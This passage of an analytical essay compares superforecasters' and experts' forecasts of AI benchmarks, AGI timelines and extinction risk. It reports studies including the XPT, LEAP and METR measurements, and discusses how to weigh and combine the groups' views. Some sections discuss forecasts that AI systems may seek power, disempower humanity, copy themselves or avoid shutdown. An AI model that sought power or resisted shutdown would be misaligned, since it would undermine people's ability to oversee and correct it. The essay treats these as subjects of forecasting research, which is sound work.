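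But superforecasters expected hydrogen to be far cheaper and carbon capture far larger than they turned out to be, and a belief that little changes can't explain errors that large. They seem to have discounted the optimism of specialists without ignoring it. Whether that discount improves a forecast depends on which way the specialists are wrong. XPT's experts were too optimistic about climate technology and too pessimistic about AI progress, so the superforecasters' greater caution made their forecasts better on climate and worse on AI.

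Hadshar also reports that some forecasters took their base rates for the price of computing from outdated figures, and so unknowingly predicted that prices would be higher in the future than they already were. Forecasters could have made this mistake whatever their attitude to change.

Superforecasters were not always the most cautious. They expected the computation needed to train an image classifier to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra expected the requirements for much more general AI to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. The two forecasts are hard to compare because researchers usually find it easier to improve efficiency on a narrow task. Epoch later estimated a halving time of about nine months, shorter than either forecast.

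### An earlier warning

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began a forecasting contest about MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. The participants came from Hypermind, a commercial forecasting platform. Many were experienced forecasters, but they were not superforecasters in the strict sense.

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. On MMLU, they expected about 57%, and the result was about 68%. Their median MATH forecast for 2025 was about 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. AI systems almost reached that median three years early, and the best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Steinhardt warned that how the platform let people enter forecasts might have made their ranges artificially narrow.

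Steinhardt made new forecasts on 17 July 2022, while the XPT was under way. *AI forecasting two years in* describes how they turned out a year later. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so progress was slightly slower than expected on MATH and slightly faster on MMLU. Two results are very little evidence, and a one-year forecast is easier than the XPT's longer ones. Still, Steinhardt had just watched forecasters in an earlier contest badly underestimate AI, and was able to adjust without overshooting by much. XPT participants could have learned from that contest too, since its first results came out months before their own forecasts closed.

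Forecasts for 2025 were also fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey whose participants were not a superforecaster panel. It asked for the best scores on five benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
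| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI, at least when they forecast a year ahead. These forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, and o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

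### Two tests in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters invited for their strong results in geopolitical tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments.

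Most participants thought AI would match the best team on the test after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then ran the test and found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, months after the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. AI had probably also met another of the study's milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

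Most of the sample missed by at least five years, even though the experts knew the subject well. Since experts and generalist forecasters both expected progress to be slower than it was, the study is evidence that people in general underestimated AI, but it provides little evidence about whether superforecasters underestimated it more.

A good test score need not translate into practical help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI systems available in the summer of 2025, some without their usual biosecurity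 safeguards. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were closest for both groups, followed by biosecurity experts. The researchers also ranked everyone's percentile forecasts on 12 questions from the study, using a score that rewards accurate and informative ranges. Ten of the top 15 forecasters were superforecasters, compared with about six expected if everyone had been equally skilled. The other five were biosecurity experts. This result is part of the limited direct evidence that superforecasters give good ranges on questions involving AI.

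The samples were small, and superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly on the two main forecasts (p = 0.73 without AI and 0.24 with it). The result also depends on very few people, since the percentages match five successes out of 76 and four out of 77.

The superforecasters' advantage came more from lower expectations of novices than from doubts about AI. Their medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third. In percentage points, the expected gains were similar, at 8 for the superforecasters and 10 for the virologists. The trial is better evidence that superforecasters can estimate how often novices fail than that they understand AI's effects.

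### Early results from LEAP

LEAP began only in 2025 and many of its questions are about 2030 or 2040, so it has added little to this record so far. One of its questions was when AI would outperform superforecasters at forecasting, as measured by ForecastBench.

The institute published the answers in February 2026, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes its summary of them. The results announced in July were more consistent with AI drawing level than pulling ahead, so they don't clearly settle that question.

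In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best AI system's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081. AI's score was improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate the gap would close in 15 months. The institute projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity probably arrived a few months before the central estimate and well inside the interval, so simple extrapolation worked well, as it had in the XPT.

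### Why a few benchmarks prove little

A calibrated forecaster would rarely see only one of four outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of one or none falling inside would be 2.7%. If all four always fell inside or outside together, that chance would be 20%. For MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad, the chance is somewhere in between, because the same advances in language models raised performance on all of them.

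Correlation between the four results also weakens the comparison with experts. Experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and gave the other three results 2.2 to 3.5 times the probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the tests were independent. If all four results occurred because language models improved faster than expected, they would count as roughly one test, and the ratio would be closer to 3 to 1.

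Timing also biases the track record, because forecasts that are too slow tend to be proven wrong before forecasts that are too fast. Suppose Ada expects AI to reach some milestone in 2028 and Ben expects it in 2045. If AI reaches it in 2026, Ben's forecast is immediately shown to be badly wrong. If AI still hasn't reached it by 2029, Ada's forecast is only slightly off so far, and critics may have to wait until the mid-2030s before they can fairly call it a failure.

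This can make good forecasters look too cautious. If AI reaches twenty milestones, one each year from 2025 to 2044, a forecaster who gives 2035 as the median date for all of them is about right overall. Yet at the end of 2026, the only milestones that can be scored are the first two, which came nine or ten years before that median. Low probabilities also allow for some surprises. If a forecaster gives ten independent milestones a 2.3% chance each, that implies a 21% chance that at least one of them happens.

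The Olympiad and the virology test are exposed to this bias, because each became a striking result when AI reached the milestone. A fair score would also count milestones that forecasters thought AI might have reached by now but that it hasn't. The MATH, MMLU and QuALITY questions are less exposed, because forecasters had to predict the best score by a set date, and the questions would have resolved however slow progress had been. On those three, superforecasters gave the results an average probability of 12% and experts gave them 30%, so the difference between the groups remains.

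The XPT's next set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of US output from software and information services. Either result could count against the view that AI will transform the economy quickly.

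## When do superforecasters expect advanced AI?

In their most recent published forecast, from spring 2026, superforecasters gave 2047 as the median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost any desk job as well as a strong professional. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. In two other recent surveys, they gave a 10% to 15% chance that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their 2022 forecasts were later and differed more from those of experts. The questions and the superforecasters varied between surveys, so it is hard to say how much superforecasters' views have changed.

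### Forecasts from 2022

The XPT had two questions about when advanced AI would arrive. One was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The other was when a single AI system would first meet four criteria: reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, answering questions well in many fields, solving programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives the median answers:

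| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year a system meets the four criteria | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute has since highlighted the contrast between 1% and 9% for 2030. But only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question, so their 9% median is one person's answer. Answers to another question show how unreliable such a small group is. Asked during the tournament whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100, five AI specialists gave a median probability of 25%. In a survey afterwards, 23 gave a median of 5%. The superforecasters' median was about 3% both times.

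Superforecasters' 90% interval for the four-criteria system was also wider than that of all experts, at 85 years compared with 68.

The wording of a question can make a large difference to the answer. In the survey after the tournament, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. A straight line between the superforecasters' Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% by 2070, three times as much. The later survey also covered more people and offered no reward for accuracy, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

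Superforecasters gave only a 3.8% chance that AI would be transformative by 2070, which the survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. Hadshar compares this with Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. The model gives about 35% by 2070 when it combines the superforecasters' forecasts for computing prices, spending and efficiency with Cotra's estimate of how much computation is needed. Superforecasters must have doubted Cotra's estimate or expected obstacles other than the cost of computing. Cotra's definition of transformative AI also differs from the survey's because it doesn't require a particular rate of growth.

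One XPT team traced its members' disagreement to how much history they used. Some projected from the impressive AI systems of the previous year or two, and expected advanced AI within a decade. Others looked back over about 75 years in which many optimistic predictions about AI had failed. Several teams reported doubts that larger versions of existing systems would be enough to reach advanced AI without a new breakthrough.

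Other skilled forecasters expected much faster progress. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human from the top 5% who has access to experts. Unlike the XPT's participants, Samotsvety had seen ChatGPT when it made its forecast.

### Good Judgment's forecasts in 2023

Good Judgment next asked superforecasters to assess an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each of the argument's six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) sets the superforecasters' median probabilities from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's own:

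| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 80% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 58% | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
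| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 5% | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| All six are true | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters considered such systems more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did. Their lower estimate of the risk came from the last three premises, not from longer timelines. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to only 0.2%, but this product need not equal the median of their overall answers. Replacing their last three probabilities with Carlsmith's raises the product to 10%, twice Carlsmith's own estimate.

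Good Judgment also asked about AGI, and the superforecasters gave it a 40% chance by 2070, half the probability they gave to the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ but questions whether they differ enough to justify the gap. The forecast is also about three times the 13% from the survey after the XPT, which had closed months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two, but the group of superforecasters and the definition also changed. Good Judgment's forecasters discussed the questions as a team before their final update, while those in the earlier survey answered alone.

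### The chance of rapid progress by 2030

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 had a much nearer deadline. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can compress years of research into months or days, outperform every freelance software engineer and paralegal, write a book worthy of a 2025 Pulitzer Prize, and run robots that help in any home or factory. AI must do these things as cheaply and reliably as people, but society need not have adopted it. Karger and colleagues report these median forecasts for the scenario:

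| Group | Economic survey, October 2025 to February 2026 | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 15% |
| Public | 19% | 20% |

In both surveys, superforecasters were less confident of rapid progress than AI experts, but they agreed with LEAP's computer scientists. Their median for the slow scenario fell from 40.5% in the first survey to 26% in the second. The researchers say the differences between the surveys could come from timing or from who took part.

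In the economic survey, these percentages are participants' estimates of how likely a panel of experts would be to choose the rapid scenario, out of the three, as the best overall match for the state of AI in 2030. This is not quite the same as the probability of rapid progress, because the panel could make a mistake or could choose the rapid scenario even if parts of it had not come true.

LEAP's original wording caused a dispute. In its first wave, in summer 2025, people had to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute summarised the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress. That November, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that people had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects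 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. (That figure is an average from 2025. The 23% in the table is the AI experts' median from 2026.)

Suppose Maria thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She should therefore expect "rapid" to get (0.1 × 80%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 17% of the votes. Anyone who reads that answer as her probability of rapid progress will think she considers it considerably more likely than she does.

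It is unclear how many people answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it as asking for a plain probability. The institute's researchers defended using a panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the researchers need an agreed result to score the forecasts. The problem affects the size of the percentages more than the comparison between groups, since everyone was asked the same question.

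Critics also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that the survey had no option for less progress. One of the report's researchers replied that "best match" covers slower progress too, and that some participants had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

### Forecasts from spring 2026

LEAP asked about the arrival of AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile worker in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

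According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80%. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

All of these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters gave that an 80% chance, so their overall probability of AGI by 2047 was only about 40%. With an 80% chance of arrival, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. For the experts, that happens around 2057 or 2058. If the superforecasters' distribution has a similar shape, a rough estimate is that they consider AGI more likely than not by about 2055.

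One of LEAP's next two waves was about the risks of AI and the other was about its benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the wave on benefits.

### How far have they moved since 2022?

Superforecasters' median date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the XPT to 2047 in LEAP. But the LEAP date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and removing that assumption reduces the shift to about five years. However, LEAP's definition is much more demanding. A system could pass a Turing test, answer questions, solve interview problems and master an old video game and still be a poor accountant or lawyer. Superforecasters' expectations have therefore probably moved by more than five years, but we can't tell from these two questions how much more.

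Their forecast for 2030 rose from 1% to between 10% and 15%, but here too the questions differ. The 2022 question depended on a public statement by one philosopher, while the later ones depend on how a panel would choose among three descriptions. The probability of AGI by 2100 rose only from 75% to 80%, which suggests that superforecasters changed their minds more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would.

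Over the same period, the experts' median date went from 2046 to 2050. LEAP used a stricter definition and different experts, so the later date doesn't show that experts became more sceptical. Many of the XPT's experts had links to the effective altruism movement, while LEAP recruited more widely. The forecasts of superforecasters and experts are now clearly closer together, but this may be partly due to the choice of experts.

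The clearest evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds comes from LEAP, which asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, to "technology of the century", the level of electricity. The question measures AI's impact rather than when advanced AI will arrive, but the answers show that superforecasters were still raising their expectations of AI, and faster than experts were.

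### Comparison with measured progress

LEAP's spring survey also included forecasts that can be compared with measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then estimates the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, which it calls the system's time horizon. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were:

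| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both questions, but even their forecasts soon looked slow. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to the forecasts for the end of the year.

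The superforecasters' date for eight-hour tasks, mid-2028, also looks late. Going from an 80% horizon of just over three hours to one of eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Each doubling would have to take about 19 months for the horizon to reach eight hours as late as mid-2028, yet the Mythos preview had roughly doubled it in a single step.

The same measurements allow a rough check on the 2030 scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days (about 40 working hours). In May 2026, the Mythos preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. It could presumably do somewhat longer tasks with a 50% success rate, which is closer to the slow scenario's standard. More than four years remained before the end of 2030.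 This fast progress in software makes the slow scenario less likely to be the best match in 2030. It is weaker evidence for the rapid scenario, because METR's test covers software tasks, while the scenarios also include research, creative work and robotics.

AI researchers' forecasts vary more than the gap between superforecasters and LEAP's experts would suggest. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a 2024 paper that Karger and colleagues cite. The researchers' median forecast was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, the same year that superforecasters now give for a less demanding milestone. But the paper is too old to show what researchers think now. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that developers would probably build it during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.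 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that it might arrive in five to ten years. Company leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

### Timelines and the risk of extinction

Superforecasters and experts disagree much more about whether AI will kill everyone than about when it will become capable. In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI specialists at 3%. In a later survey, assuming that AGI or transformative AI would exist by 2070 more than quadrupled superforecasters' estimate, but only to 1%. Their longer timelines therefore explain part of their low estimate, but most of the disagreement would probably remain if both groups expected AGI on the same date.

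Superforecasters are less sceptical about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62%. Both groups thought that if such an event occurs, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035.

The most detailed study of the disagreement was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant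 spent 31.

During the study, the sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study counted extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

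The groups barely disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the groups could still disagree widely about when, because someone who expects such AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both answer 90%.

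The two groups disagreed widely about what would happen afterwards. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

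The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most forecasts of AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were even weaker cruxes, so even much faster progress on tests like METR's might do little to narrow the two sides' disagreement about extinction.

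## How much should their views on AI timelines count?

How much weight superforecasters' views should get depends on whose forecasts are the alternative. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20%, while its experts put it at about 45%. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts had almost the same median year for AGI, 2047 and 2050 respectively, so the division of weight between those two groups now hardly matters.

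The choice matters much more when the alternative to superforecasters is specialists in AI forecasting. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean that a company would rather have AI systems do its research alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is narrower than AGI, but they expect an "intelligence explosion" in the same year, so the difference in definition probably explains little of the twenty-year gap between their forecast and the superforecasters'.

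Todd (2025) compared five kinds of people who forecast AGI and concluded that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

### Reasons to defer to them

Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, which few other people who forecast AI have. Working at an AI company shows that someone knows the subject, but not that they can forecast it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that even subject experts often forecast poorly in their own area.

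According to the same report, superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another. Superforecasters earned their title on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions, and they only tied with experts in the XPT, where the questions were longer-term and more technical. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. The tournament record is therefore a good reason to expect superforecasters to give sensible probabilities, but a much weaker reason to expect them to predict the right decade for AGI.

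Superforecasters also have more practice with probabilities than AI researchers, whose answers can depend heavily on the question. According to Sarma and colleagues, a large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Superforecasters' answers can vary with the question too. Within a few months of each other, two groups of them gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and a 40% chance, under different definitions.

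Finally, most superforecasters have less at stake. Company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and someone who has built a career on the dangers of AI may find it hard to conclude that AI is far away. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Independence removes one source of bias, but the forecasters with the largest stake, AI company leaders, have done rather well so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. The comparison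 is informal and covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favors optimistic forecasts, but it is still evidence against dismissing the leaders' forecasts as marketing.

### Reasons not to

The most direct objection is that superforecasters have underestimated AI by more than experts have. The four XPT results are the best evidence, and more has emerged since. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, according to Todd, but it had already reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July.

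But AI experts have made mistakes at least as large. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026, almost three decades earlier.

The experts are also self-selected. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and many of the XPT's experts had links to the effective altruism movement. This makes them a poor guide to what the whole field believes, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. So far, people with unusually high expectations of AI have often been closer to the truth than the broader field.

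A further objection is that technical knowledge matters more for forecasting AI than for forecasting geopolitics. Most educated people grow up with news about wars and elections, and there are many comparable cases in history. AI has few precedents, and a forecaster needs to know which trends are likely to continue. In 2025, for example, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

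Todd blames two mistakes: assuming a rate of progress halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower trend before it, and thinking about scores on an ordinary scale. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but the second gain looks five times as big. Todd says the forecasts improved once both mistakes were corrected.

Superforecasters can learn such lessons too, and there is some evidence that they have. In spring 2026 they forecast faster growth in METR's time horizons than LEAP's experts did. Lack of technical knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to discount their 2022 forecasts than their recent ones.

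Technical specialists can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 to 18 months. This is a real error, but it is much smaller than a disagreement of two decades.

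### Does short-run accuracy go with any view of the long run?

The XPT's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Once 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

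Within the XPT, better forecasters worried neither more nor less than the others. This undercuts a common argument for the superforecasters' low estimates, that better forecasters worry less.

The XPT compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run opinions, so it doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. To test that, researchers would have to compare short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, which nobody will know for decades.

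The test was also weak. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, and participants' accuracy varied little. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were −0.25, with better forecasters tending to worry less, and skill explained 40% of the variation in scores and luck the rest, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be −0.25 × √0.4, or about −0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study would miss this one nearly half the time.

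The finding is also about risk rather than dates, although the two are connected. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that the sceptics in its adversarial collaboration initially put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned experts put it at 25%. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the two groups gave 30% and 40%. The broader definition explains part of the convergence, but much of the disagreement about this century seems to be about timing. So we probably can't use short-run accuracy to decide whose timeline to trust either, at least until more questions resolve in 2030.

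### How far should the four AI results move us?

Bayes' rule offers a way to turn the XPT's AI results into a change of weight. Start with the odds that the experts' view of AI progress is a better guide than the superforecasters'. Then multiply those odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened. For the four AI results, that ratio is about 65 to 1 if they are independent and about 3 to 1 if they amount to a single observation. If they are worth two independent observations, it is about 8 to 1. The table shows how much confidence in the superforecasters' view should remain in each case:

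| Confidence beforehand | After 3 to 1 | After 8 to 1 | After 65 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 11% | 2% |
| 80% | 57% | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | 75% | 53% | 12% |

Someone who strongly trusted superforecasters at the start could reasonably still favour them after a ratio of 3 to 1 against them, but not after a ratio of 65 to 1.

The larger figure is probably too high even if the results are independent. For the three test scores, it uses the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, but a strict comparison would use the chance of that exact score. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY would fall from 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the product of all four ratios would fall to about 21.

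A bigger limitation is that the calculation compares only two groups, and the results surprised both. A forecaster who gave each result a 60% chance would beat the experts by about 65 to 1, the same margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters. The results therefore favour people who expected faster progress than either group did, and it would be odd to use them only to justify moving from one slow forecast to a slightly faster one.

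The update also can't take anyone outside the range of the two views. Suppose a person starts with 80% confidence in the superforecasters and uses the XPT forecasts for AGI, 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050 for superforecasters, against 9% and 46% for AI specialists. The averages change as follows:

| Forecast | Before the update | After 3 to 1 | After 65 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 2.6% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
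| AGI by 2050 | 26% | 31% | 45% |

Even near-total trust in the specialists leaves AGI by 2030 unlikely, because they thought so too.

None of this tests the step from benchmarks to AGI. Someone could expect AI to pass every exam by 2027 and still think reliable office work will take until 2050, and a person who predicted the scores badly could still be right about when AI will do office work. The four results are some evidence of who understood the pace of research between 2022 and 2025, but much weaker evidence of how many obstacles remain after the tests are solved. Superforecasters have also revised their forecasts since 2022, so the update applies fully only to earlier views that many of them no longer hold.

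### The method of combining can matter as much as the weights

Anyone who gives weight to both groups has to choose how to combine their answers. The simple average of 1% and 9% is 5%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds here are 1/99 and 9/91, and the square root of their product is about 0.032, which converts back to a probability of about 3%. If the experts get three times the superforecasters' weight, the average of the probabilities rises from 5% to 7%.

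| Method | 1% and 9% | 15% and 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 5% | 19% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 18.7% |
| Average with triple weight on experts | 7% | 21% |

The right-hand column uses the LEAP forecasts of rapid progress by 2030 that superforecasters and AI experts made in February 2026. The averaging method makes almost no difference there because the two forecasts are close and neither is near zero. With forecasts of 1% and 9%, the choice of method can offset a large change in weights. Giving experts triple weight in the geometric mean produces 5.3%, almost the same as the 5% from a simple average with equal weights.

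The simple average suits someone who thinks one group is right about AI but can't tell which. If 1% and 9% are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making noisy estimates from much the same evidence, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the superforecasters had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average would hardly change, at 4.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.3%.

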